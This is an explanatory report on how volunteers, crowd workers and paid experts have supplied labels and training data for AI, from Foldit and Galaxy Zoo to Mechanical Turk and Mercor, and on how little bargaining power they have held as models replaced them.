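A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. The biochemist David Baker's laboratory used to predict these shapes with a program that ran on volunteers' home computers and displayed its progress as a screen saver. In an interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better than the program. His group turned the problem into Foldit, an online game in which players fold a protein on screen and earn points for realistic shapes.

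Foldit's best-known success came in 2011 with a protein from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Scientists often need a fairly accurate guess at a protein's structure before they can work it out from X-ray measurements. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* reports that a model made by Foldit players provided that guess, and that the resulting structure could help in designing antiviral drugs. According to *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, a team of players produced the most accurate result in a later contest to fit a structure to X-ray data, ahead of trained crystallographers, students and automatic programs.

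In 2021, 13 years after Foldit began, DeepMind published the version of AlphaFold that could accurately predict the structures of most proteins without human players. Unlike Zoobot, AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that scientists had determined by experiment, not from the players' work, so the players would not have delayed it by refusing to play.

Baker says in the interview that Foldit moved from predicting protein structures to designing new proteins. Players have since also worked on correcting errors in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures. For *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 poor-quality structures to repair, one at a time, and received about 80,000 solutions for each. An automatic repair program then refined both the best solution and the original entry. Starting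 from the players' version gave a better overall quality score in 43 of the 58 cases.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the quality score and the game both reward physically plausible shapes. The fit to the experimental data changed significantly in only eight cases, improving in four and getting worse in four. Some winning players had used only scripts and automated tools, which Petrides and colleagues take as a sign that software could do more of the fitting. Still, the players added something to what the repair program could do alone. Programs that predict protein structures depend on the accuracy of the same archive, so the players may now be helping to improve the successors to the software that replaced them.

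### Neurons

A connectome is a map of the connections between the neurons in a brain. To make one, researchers slice the brain very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one image to the next. In 2012 members of the public began helping with the tracing by playing the game EyeWire. Software now produces a first draft, but people have to correct it because it often splits one neuron into pieces or joins two separate ones.

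The same community later worked on FlyWire, a map of an adult fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that correcting the map's 139,255 neurons took 33 person-years, or almost half an hour per neuron if a person-year is 2,000 hours. Fly researchers corrected many of the neurons that interested them, and central teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest, with contributions from citizen scientists. A newer map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord took 29 expert proofreaders about 44 person-years, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Much of the work left for people therefore went to trained staff and researchers instead of volunteers.

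Proofreaders' corrections are also training data. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a network on 40,000 decisions by proofreaders of the male fly map about whether to join two pieces. Only about one in five of the suggested joins was right. A proofreader who checked only the fifth of suggestions that the network ranked highest would find 90% of the correct joins.

Huang and colleagues then used the network on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them to neurons, with an expected error rate below 3%. This would have taken people about four years. The project had too many fragments to check by hand, so in this case the software did not take work away from anyone. It made the map 1.3 percentage points more complete. Huang and colleagues thought manual proofreading would probably still be needed in the near term.

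General-purpose AI models may change that. In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on images of neurons, without giving the models special training. The best reached 75–85% accuracy at deciding which pieces belonged together, where guessing would give 50%, but the models were generally poor at detecting when the software had wrongly joined two neurons. Trained students did better. Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

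Fourteen years after EyeWire began, people are still correcting connectomes, partly because researchers want larger maps as well as cheaper ones. If software cuts the time people spend on each neuron by 80% and the next brain has five times as many neurons, the total human work stays the same.

### Wildlife

Snapshot Serengeti uses 225 motion-triggered cameras in a Tanzanian national park. When the project put its images online in 2012, volunteers cleared an 18-month backlog within three days (*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*). The system stopped showing an image set after five people in a row had found nothing in it, after ten had named the same species, or after 25 answers in total (Swanson 2015, *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*).

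Five years after the launch, Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, measured how much of this work neural networks could take over. They trained the networks on the volunteers' labels and looked for a way to match the volunteers' accuracy, which was 96.6% when experts checked the species:

1. About 75% of the images contain no animal. A network could tell empty images from the rest with 96.8% accuracy, so it could process all of the empty ones.
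2. For the other 25%, the networks gave an answer only when they were confident enough. They could identify the species in 97.2% of these images while still matching the volunteers.
3. Together, this covers 75% + (97.2% × 25%) = 99.3% of the data.

Norouzzadeh and colleagues estimate that this would have saved more than 17,000 hours of work on 3.2 million images, leaving about 22,000 images for people. However, they had no expert labels for the empty images and assumed that volunteers were 96.6% accurate on those too. They also left out images with more than one species, about 5% of the total.

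The networks were much worse at counting animals. They gave the right number in 63% of images, compared with 90% for volunteers, and could match the volunteers' accuracy on fewer than half of the images that contained animals. They also did worse on rare species, for which they had fewer training examples. These species can be of more interest to scientists, so a network could get most answers right by recognising wildebeest and zebras and still miss the animals that conservationists most want to find.

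The study shows how much of the labelling could have been automated in 2017, but not how much the project then handed over to software. It also shows that the easiest three quarters of the work, looking at pictures of grass, could be automated within five years.

### Whether projects still need volunteers

Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo, has launched more than 500 projects and has nearly three million registered volunteers, according to *Crowdsourcing Star-Formation Research and the Power of Participatory Science* (2025). That number counts everyone who has ever signed up, so it would not fall if most of them stopped. Hours worked are a better measure. According to *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026), volunteers gave Zooniverse 1.6 million hours in 2023, as much as 800 people working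 full time. At the US minimum wage, their work would have cost $11.6 million.

So people were still doing a lot of this work a year after Galaxy Zoo switched to model predictions. But a single year does not show a trend, and AI has improved greatly since 2023. The hours volunteers gave also measure how much they wanted to help, which may differ from how much the projects needed them.

Fortson and colleagues argue that volunteers and AI complement each other. In Stall Catchers, a project on Alzheimer's disease, software filters short videos of blood vessels in the brain, and players judge whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. In a NASA project, software finds possible pairs of stars that pass in front of each other, and volunteers check them. Several contributors to their report run or study citizen science projects, including Zooniverse, so they have an interest in concluding that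 these projects have a future.

The results of particular projects offer some independent support. In the Cosmic Dawn round of Galaxy Zoo, volunteers worked on more than 41,000 galaxies, and experts who followed up the results confirmed 57 gravitational lenses, all listed in *Galaxy Zoo* (2025). These are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. Early results in *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025), from more than 2,500 volunteers, suggest that people and AI together identify complicated radio sources better than automated methods alone. Volunteers were particularly good with rare or ambiguous objects.

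Even finding oddities may not remain a human speciality. Nobody asked the Galaxy Zoo volunteers to label groups of several merging galaxies, but Walmsley and colleagues found such groups using features Zoobot had learned for other purposes. Researchers have also used Zoobot to recommend unusual galaxies to astronomers.

Doubts about the need for people have reached the field of human computation itself. In *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025) review 250 papers from the field's main conference and observe that generative AI can now complete many tasks that researchers used to give to crowds. The words "crowd" and "worker" stopped appearing together in the conference's titles and abstracts in 2023, while papers on people and AI making decisions together became more common.

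### What volunteers could bargain for

Volunteers have an excellent fallback, since they give up only a hobby if they leave. But individual volunteers have little leverage, because the project loses so little when one leaves. In the first Galaxy Zoo, losing a volunteer meant that some galaxies had 37 classifications instead of 38.

A small group of enthusiasts could slow a project considerably if they all stopped at once. In the first Galaxy Zoo, the most common number of classifications per person was about 30, but a few people made more than 100,000 each. In the Euclid campaign, too, a small share of the volunteers supplied most of the answers. However, almost anyone can learn the task from a short tutorial, and organisers can call for more help. When Galaxy Zoo sent newsletters to its registered users, the rate of classification rose sharply and stayed higher.

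Organisers do make concessions to keep volunteers interested. The Euclid team avoided showing them too many featureless galaxies, partly because these might discourage them. It also credits the volunteers by name on a website, and one of the catalogue's authors is a citizen scientist. The database of repaired proteins names the Foldit player behind a structure if the player agrees. Organisers offer these terms because volunteers can leave, much as website visitors got easier CAPTCHAs because site owners wanted their business.

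Volunteers cannot take back the answers they have already given. If every Galaxy Zoo volunteer stopped tomorrow, anyone could still download Zoobot, and it would work as well as before on the surveys it was trained on. Volunteers had the most leverage over how scientists used AI before the models had learned from them. A worker who teaches a machine her job faces the same problem, but she also loses wages when the machine takes over. Zooniverse volunteers take part largely because they want to contribute to science, so they may welcome a model that finishes the catalogue sooner. People who label data for pay are in a weaker position because they depend on the next task for income.

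Fortson and colleagues recommend giving volunteers a real say in how projects use AI and their data, including ways to consent or opt out. An individual right to opt out would change little, since removing one person's answers from 100 million would hardly affect a model. A collective right could matter more, but mainly while a project still needs new answers, such as when a new telescope starts work. Volunteers would need to obtain it before then or rely on the organisers' goodwill.

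One reply is that many projects keep volunteers for reasons other than the lack of a machine to replace them. Volunteers learn how science works, they sometimes discover things nobody was looking for, and their involvement builds public support for research. Fortson and colleagues count education and public trust among the benefits of citizen science, and want projects to balance productivity against what participants learn. A better classifier does not make these benefits obsolete. For example, if a project aims to teach a student to recognise a spiral galaxy, having software recognise it for her defeats that aim.

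This is a good reason to expect citizen science to survive, and it may apply to other activities that people value for their own sake. It does much less to protect bargaining power. When a project exists to benefit its participants, they are more like a museum's visitors than its suppliers. The museum has to attract visitors, and they can complain or stay away, but whoever funds it decides whether it stays open. Fortson and colleagues list the lack of stable funding among the main problems for citizen science platforms. Volunteers can help solve it as voters and taxpayers who want governments to fund such projects, and that influence does not depend on sorting galaxies better than a machine.

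## Labelling images and text by hand

Small children can name what they see in a photograph, but in the early 2000s computers mostly could not. The first large attempt to solve this problem was the ESP Game, which, like Galaxy Zoo, relied on people who did the work for fun. Two players saw the same picture and independently typed words for it, trying to match each other. If both typed "dog", the picture probably showed a dog. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish estimated in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* that players could label most images on the web within months if the game became as popular as other online games.

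Google licensed the game in 2006 and shut down its version in September 2011, when it closed Google Labs, its site for experimental products, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013). Programs could not yet match people at labelling images, so a labelling project can end before machines catch up.

The game's labels were of limited use for training software. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) noted that players in a hurry typed "bird" where a researcher might need "sparrow". Labels could also be ambiguous, since a word such as "bank" could mean a river bank or a financial institution.

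### How a task was posted and paid

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 and sold it as "artificial artificial intelligence". A customer's program sent a question to the service and received an answer, much as if another program had worked it out. The name comes from a chess-playing machine of 1769 that had a human chess master hidden inside. A task went through four steps:

1. The customer, whom Amazon called a requester, wrote the task, set the price and chose how many people should do it. Requesters could exclude workers with a poor record, for example anyone with less than 95% of their past work approved.
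2. The requester deposited the workers' pay plus Amazon's fee, which was 10% in 2006 and later 20%.
3. A worker accepted the task and submitted an answer before the time ran out.
4. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject the answer.

*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) describes a task in which workers looked through 480 images and selected those that showed a particular thing. The task paid $1.50, or about a third of a cent per image. A worker would earn $11.25 an hour at one second per image and $3.75 an hour at three seconds.

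The researchers rejected 1,145 of the 14,681 submissions, in some cases because the worker had selected fewer than 30 images when about 360 were likely to be right. Amazon's fee was $4,060.80, exactly 20% of the pay for the accepted submissions, so workers apparently got nothing for the rejected ones.

Requesters had good reason to check the work. Oppenlaender and colleagues cite user studies from 2008 in which almost half of the answers from Mechanical Turk were useless, for example because they were empty or copied. But the rules gave workers little protection against an unfair rejection. Amazon did not settle disputes, according to Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. Workers could write to the requester, who might not reply, and the requester owned every answer that workers submitted.

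Requesters also had more information about workers than workers had about them. Amazon kept statistics on both groups, but ACM Queue reported in 2006 that the company did not publish those on requesters. Workers later used Turkopticon, an independent tool, to find out which requesters treated people fairly.

### ImageNet

The best-known product of this market is ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs for training and testing software. In *Where have we been?* (2017), Li and Deng recall that they first considered using students. They wanted to check 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories, with about three people looking at each picture. At two pictures a second, one person working without a break would have needed 19 years.

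They also considered using software for part of the work, but a dataset made by machines could be no better than the best algorithms of the time. They used Mechanical Turk instead, where 49,000 people from 167 countries labelled pictures between 2007 and 2010.

The candidates came from image search engines, whose results were right only about 10% of the time. Workers said whether each picture showed, for example, a Burmese cat. To find out how many votes a category needed, Deng and colleagues first asked at least ten people about each picture in a sample. If two people said yes and nobody said no, there was a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. In a check of 80 categories, an average of 99.7% of the pictures were labelled correctly.

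Eight workers looked at each image in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a dataset of everyday scenes. Together they found more of the objects than any single expert did.

### What the workers earned

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser extension to record 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US minimum wage of $7.25.

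The average requester paid much more than that, at $11.58 an hour, and about a quarter paid above the minimum wage. But low-paying requesters posted far more tasks. Transcribing text from images, a common task, paid a median of $1.13 an hour, while evaluating videos paid about $10.

Tasks that workers started but never submitted made up 13% of tasks and almost a third of the recorded hours. The median abandoned task lasted only 28 seconds, so some of those hours were probably idle. Workers lost little pay directly to rejections, because requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome is known. But Hara and colleagues suggest that some workers abandoned tasks to avoid a rejection, which could have shut them out of better work later.

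Some academic projects paid more. More than 33,000 workers described and labelled images for *Visual Genome* (2016), and the researchers set prices so that people who worked continuously would earn $6 to $8 an hour. They did this to meet ethical standards for research, not because the workers had forced them to.

Workers did organise. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls joining Turkopticon as an organiser in 2020, after illness made it necessary to work from home. The group helped people deal with mistaken account suspensions and mass rejections, and its organisers met Amazon staff to propose changes. Kauffman judges that workers still bore the platform's risks and had little power over its rules.

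As with CAPTCHAs, competition between workers probably explains the low pay better than competition from machines.

### When labels trained the labeller

ImageNet's labels helped machines take over the task. In the project's annual contest, a program could make five guesses about what a picture showed. The best program's error rate fell from about 28% in 2010 to 6.8% in 2014 and about 3% in 2016. A person who took the same test had an error rate of 5.1%. The person often confused similar categories or did not know that the right one existed, so the contest was harder for people than the yes-or-no questions on Mechanical Turk, but it shows that machines had become good at naming objects.

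Many uses of computer vision also need an object's exact outline, known as a mask. Drawing one by hand for COCO took about a minute and a half. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, describe how Meta used professional annotators to train a model that could do it alone:

| Stage | What people did | Human time per mask | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted manual | Clicked on objects and corrected the model's outlines | 34 seconds, falling to 14 | 4.3 million |
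| Semi-automatic | Outlined objects that the model had missed | 34 seconds | 5.9 million |
| Automatic | Nothing | None | 1.1 billion |

Meta retrained the model six times during the first stage and five times during the second, using the masks people had just made. The time per mask went back up in the second stage because the model had already outlined the easier objects. In the third stage, the model started from a grid of 1,024 points on each picture, proposed outlines for whatever lay under each point and kept the ones it was most confident in.

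At these speeds, people spent roughly 70,000 to 100,000 hours on the first two stages. Making all 1.1 billion masks at 14 seconds each would have taken more than four million hours. The dataset Meta released contains only masks from the automatic stage.

To check quality, annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic masks. In 94% of cases, the original and corrected masks overlapped by more than 90% (shared area divided by combined area). Earlier studies had put agreement between two human annotators at 85–91% on the same measure. The comparison favours the model because people who start from an existing outline may leave small errors alone. Even so, by 2023 the model could outline most objects about as well as people could. Neither the model nor the annotators recorded the objects' names.

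Video labelling changed in a similar way. For *SAM 2* (2024), help from a model cut annotation time per frame from 37.8 seconds to 7.4. *SurgSLOT* (2025) reports that one annotator working on surgical videos made three masks a minute by hand and 26 with a model's help. As the model improved, people moved from drawing masks to checking them.

Checking can be automated too. For SAM 3, released in November 2025, Meta trained language models to judge whether a mask was accurate and whether any object was missing. This roughly doubled the speed of the process, and people concentrated on the cases that were difficult for the software.

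### Sorting and writing text

Workers on Mechanical Turk also labelled text, for example by marking whether a tweet supported or opposed a policy. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for sorting tweets and news articles, and checked both against labels from trained research assistants. ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the workers'. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about one thirtieth as much as a worker's.

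The same year, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* repeats the upper figure as if it applied to all work on the site. A chatbot saves much more time on a summary than on a yes-or-no question, so the share was probably lower for simpler tasks.

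Amazon's rules prohibited automated answers, but a worker who used a chatbot could finish more tasks and earn more per hour. That gain could last only until customers learned that a chatbot was writing the summaries, because they could then pay for the chatbot directly.

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but labels that are accurate on average can still lead researchers to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, then tested hypotheses with the models' labels. Even with the best models, about a third of the conclusions were wrong when judged against human labels, because small errors that lean in one direction can create or hide a difference between groups.

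Researchers can reduce this risk by having people label a sample and comparing the results. This requires far fewer human labels, as with Zoobot. Surveys are different because researchers who want to know people's opinions need answers from people. Survey workers have only their own answers to sell, and they destroy the value of those answers when they pass off a chatbot's as their own.

### Ranking a model's answers

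Language models also created a new kind of labelling. It is hard to write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use such choices in three steps:

1. People compare several answers to the same question.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. If it scores two answers at 3 and 2, it predicts that people will choose the first with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%.
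3. The developers train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with about 40 contractors. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. People preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's, even when the new model was less than a hundredth of the size. The contractors' work was very valuable to OpenAI, but the reward model could then make millions of similar judgements without them.

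Developers soon replaced some of the human choices with AI choices as well. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model pick the less harmful of two answers according to a list of written principles. People still wrote the principles and judged which answers were helpful. Google's *RLAIF* (2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback for training models to summarise text. Human judges preferred the model trained on AI feedback to an earlier version 71% of the time, and preferred the model trained on human feedback to that earlier version 73% of the time.

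People don't need to rank answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from a Chinese AI company, describes training a model on mathematics and programming problems by comparing its final answers with known solutions and running its code against tests. An early version's score on an American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70% without anyone ranking its answers. For harder questions that have no simple check, companies increasingly pay specialists.

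### The end of Mechanical Turk

In 2018 Amazon tried to reposition Mechanical Turk as a tool for labelling AI training data, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026) confirm that it closed permanently on 30 September. Two other Amazon services, which companies used to label data and to have people review a machine's output, also lost access to Mechanical Turk's workers.

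TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* reports that Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk, although AI had taken over some of the simple tasks. Some insurance and travel companies still relied on the workers and had to look for a replacement, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, and some people still worked on the platform more or less full time. The decision, like Google's closure of the ESP Game, is weak evidence about what machines could do.

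The closure is better evidence about bargaining power. Workers had about a month's notice, and Kauffman found that most of the workers she encountered learned of the closure from one another. Amazon promised to pay for approved work, but the workers had no way to keep the market open, even though they had helped train the systems that were replacing them.

Krista Pawloski, who began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008, is more hopeful. In *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times, she argues that human labour fuelled the rise of AI and can also be used to halt it. This could work only for labels that developers still need, because workers, like Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, cannot take back labels they have already supplied.

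### How long the work lasted

| Task | Opening | Parity | Years from opening to parity | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 2003 | Between 2014 and 2016 | 11–13 | No clear date |
| Outlining objects | 2005 | About 2023 | About 18 | 2023 for Meta's dataset; partial elsewhere |
| Sorting short texts | 2005 | 2023, for some common tasks | About 18 | No clear date |

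The opening dates in the table come from the ESP Game, LabelMe (an early outlining project), and Mechanical Turk. Researchers paid people to label text long before 2005, so the third task began earlier than its date in the table.

Displacement is harder to date because nobody has a full count of the hours people spend on labelling. Oppenlaender and colleagues found that the field's main research conference shifted gradually from labelling and quality control towards fairness, trust and joint decisions by people and AI, starting in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

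Meta's model displaced human annotators almost as soon as it matched them, because Meta both employed the annotators and trained the model, and could stop asking for image masks once the model was good enough. On Mechanical Turk, thousands of customers each had to decide when to switch, and some were still buying human work three years after ChatGPT had outperformed crowd workers.

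## Experts paid to train AI models

As machines took over simple labelling, AI companies began to spend more on human help. They now pay lawyers, doctors, chefs and screenwriters to show models what good professional work looks like. Most hire them through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes this as the one clear example of new work that AI has created. This work is also the strongest evidence that new human-only niches can replace those that machines take over.

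### What the experts produce

Software can test code automatically, but not a legal opinion or a marketing plan. AI companies therefore pay people who know the field to produce four kinds of material:

- A rubric lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each item is worth.
- An ideal answer gives the model something to imitate, sometimes with an account of every step the expert took.
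- A test task, which workers call a "stumper", is a request that the current model gets wrong.
- A practice environment is a simulated workplace, with documents, email and software, where a model can attempt longer jobs.

Suppose a tenant asks a model whether the landlord can keep a deposit. A lawyer's rubric might give 5 points for the correct legal deadline, 3 for noticing that the landlord never listed any damage, and 2 for suggesting a written demand. It might subtract 4 for citing a case that does not exist. An answer with the right deadline, the written demand and an invented case would score 3 out of 10. The lawyer writes the rubric only once. Another model can then use it to score thousands of answers, and the developer can use those scores to improve the model that wrote them.

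Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for The Verge. Some had built practice environments for Mercor by acting as the staff of an imaginary company, such as a mining firm considering building data centres. Each team wrote a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. Other workers then looked for tasks in this setting that a model would fail, and wrote the rubrics and ideal answers for them.

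### How fast the market has grown

Mercor, founded in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* made public the company documents containing this figure, and 茄子 (2026) summarised them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June, Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion. If that is June's revenue multiplied by twelve, Mercor took in about $167 million that month and an average of $89 million in each of the five months before. One busy month can make an annualised figure much higher than what a company earns in a year.

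About two thirds of this money goes to the contractors. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that Mercor was paying about 30,000 of them more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average. That total is close to two thirds of $2 billion a year, which is about $3.7 million a day. Bloomberg had earlier reported more than $2 million a day, a figure Moneywise repeats.

Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has grown even faster. The Information put its annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier. Surge AI was worth $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year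 before. Valuations measure what investors expect, but the revenue shows that AI companies already pay large sums for human expertise.

### What experts earn

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the highest rate in the table below. The other rates come from AI Productivity, a technology website.

| Worker | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | $400 |
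| Dermatologist working on medical tools | Up to $250 |
| Poet working on emotional expression | $150 |
| Social media marketer writing video captions | $45 |
| Worker labelling data for Meta | $21, later $16 |

A dermatologist on the top rate would earn Mercor's average daily pay of $133 in about half an hour, and the caption writer would need three hours. Most contractors must therefore work few hours or earn much less than the widely reported rates.

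The hours are also unpredictable. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker describes joining a project that was meant to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months, or about 170 hours. It ended without notice after two weeks, when the worker had logged about 20 hours. At $150 an hour, the worker would have earned $3,000 instead of about $26,000.

High pay does not prove that experts have leverage over AI companies. An attorney who can charge clients $400 an hour has a good fallback, which raises her pay even if the AI company could easily find another attorney. A better test of leverage is what happens when a company makes its terms worse.

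### Pay cuts and other changes

In November 2025, Mercor suddenly ended a project for Meta in which workers labelled what appeared in Instagram videos. The project had about 5,000 workers at its peak, and they had expected it to last at least until the end of the year, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Mercor invited them to join another project, which workers told Dzieza was the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21, except that they could no longer send each other direct messages. Mercor promised steadier work and higher limits on hours, according to AI Productivity. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and several other states, but people there kept working because they needed the money.

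Terms also got worse for professionals with rarer skills. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that, as projects went on, the company demanded more, allowed less time and paid less. A retail specialist had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. Software recorded what workers did on their computers, and Mercor could deduct time that the software counted as unproductive. Some workers switched the software off and worked unpaid to appear to meet their targets. Anyone who needed eight hours but recorded three and a half was earning 44% of the advertised rate.

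Workers could not negotiate their contracts either. Laura Kittel, an academic, thought that Mercor's contract gave its clients free use of her past and future papers. When she tried to amend it, an AI assistant told her she couldn't, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal article. Mercor said the contract covers a worker's own writing only if the worker chooses to use it on a project.

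Most contracts also require secrecy. Workers often don't know which company they are working for, and if they find out, they aren't allowed to tell anyone. Matthew McMullen, an executive in the data industry, told Dzieza that this keeps pay down because workers can't use their experience to ask for more. Someone who has spent a year improving a famous chatbot can describe that work to a new client only in vague terms.

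A Mercor spokesperson replied that such projects can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. That fairly describes contract work, but it also means the workers bear nearly all the risk when an AI company changes its plans.

For generalists, the greater risk was losing the work altogether. Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 annotators in September 2025, Business Insider reported, and said it would expand its specialist team tenfold. Scale had dismissed about 200 employees and 500 contractors two months earlier, soon after Meta bought 49% of the company. Wired reported that, during a dispute over pay and conditions, the Google contractor GlobalLogic had let go more than 200 people who rated AI answers.

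### A survey of American data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people for a study of data work in the United States and interviewed 15 of them or their colleagues at length. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, September 2025), covers people with specialist knowledge as well as ordinary data workers, such as those who rate Google's search results.

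The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for that time. For someone with the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce the effective wage from $15 to less than $12 an hour.

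Of these experts, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

The sample is small, and a union that wants to organise these workers helped run the survey. People with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The survey is still a useful check on advertised rates, which come from companies that want to attract applicants.

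### Lawsuits and organising

Workers have been better able to start disputes than to win better terms. By early 2026, lawyers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, and others against Surge and Scale. The lawyers argue that the companies control the work so closely that the workers are really employees. Scale was settling its case, while Moneywise describes cases against Mercor as still open.

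Employees can claim overtime pay and a minimum wage. US labour law also protects their right to form a union and bargain together, but does not extend that protection to independent contractors. A victory in court could therefore improve the workers' bargaining position as well as their pay.

Data workers in other countries have organised without waiting for such rulings. Jason Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns against low pay. In late November 2026, more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, an international network. The network plans to support labour disputes and hold a world congress in autumn 2027, Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. One participant asked how to organise without an existing community, a common problem when secrecy clauses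 stop people from discussing their work. Colleagues from Venezuela and Kenya advised talking to others in the same situation.

The network's founders take inspiration from the Kenyan association, from works councils at TikTok and two outsourcing firms in Germany, and from strikes by content moderators in Spain. German works councils have legal rights to information and consultation, and they represent people who share an employer and often a workplace. People who train models from home for several intermediaries have none of these advantages. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, contrasts them with Uber drivers, who have to be in a particular city and can campaign for rules there. If data workers in one place won higher pay, the companies could recruit somewhere else.

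### Why experts have so little leverage

One explanation is that each expert has many possible replacements. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, or about 170 for each of the 30,000 contractors it pays. Many may be inactive or not know the field a client needs. But Mercor can screen new applicants cheaply because an AI interviews each one for 20 minutes, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site. Experts compete for work as CAPTCHA solvers did, although the experts took much longer to qualify.

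There are far fewer buyers. Dzieza's sources described about half a dozen companies that buy this data in bulk, and model developers supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. 茄子 reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed by July. This suggests that Mercor has less power than 周 (2026) claims in *揭秘Mercor*, which describes it as an outsourcing company that can take OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat. Mercor can't cut off developers' supply while Surge, Scale and Handshake sell similar services, and its contractors have even less power to withhold their work.

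The other explanation is that the experts' work reduces the need for experts. A linguist told Dzieza that he had written three or four rubrics a week for about a year. By late 2025, the models could answer questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and he was lucky to find one task a week that they would fail. The project ended, and five months later he still had no new work.

Competition better explains the pay cut on the Meta project, because the client still wanted the same work done. A union might have prevented that cut, but it could not have saved the linguist's job, because training the models no longer required his knowledge. A union could have helped him only by bargaining earlier, while the models were still getting his questions wrong.

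Competition also stops experts from charging for the future work they lose. Suppose a country has 1,000 tax advisers and a model needs to learn from 50 of them. Afterwards, each of the 1,000 will lose $20,000 of future income. If one adviser refuses, the AI company will hire another and she will lose the $20,000 anyway, so she is better off accepting even $5,000 to teach the model. If all 50 trainers accept that amount, they receive $250,000 in total, while the profession loses $20 million.

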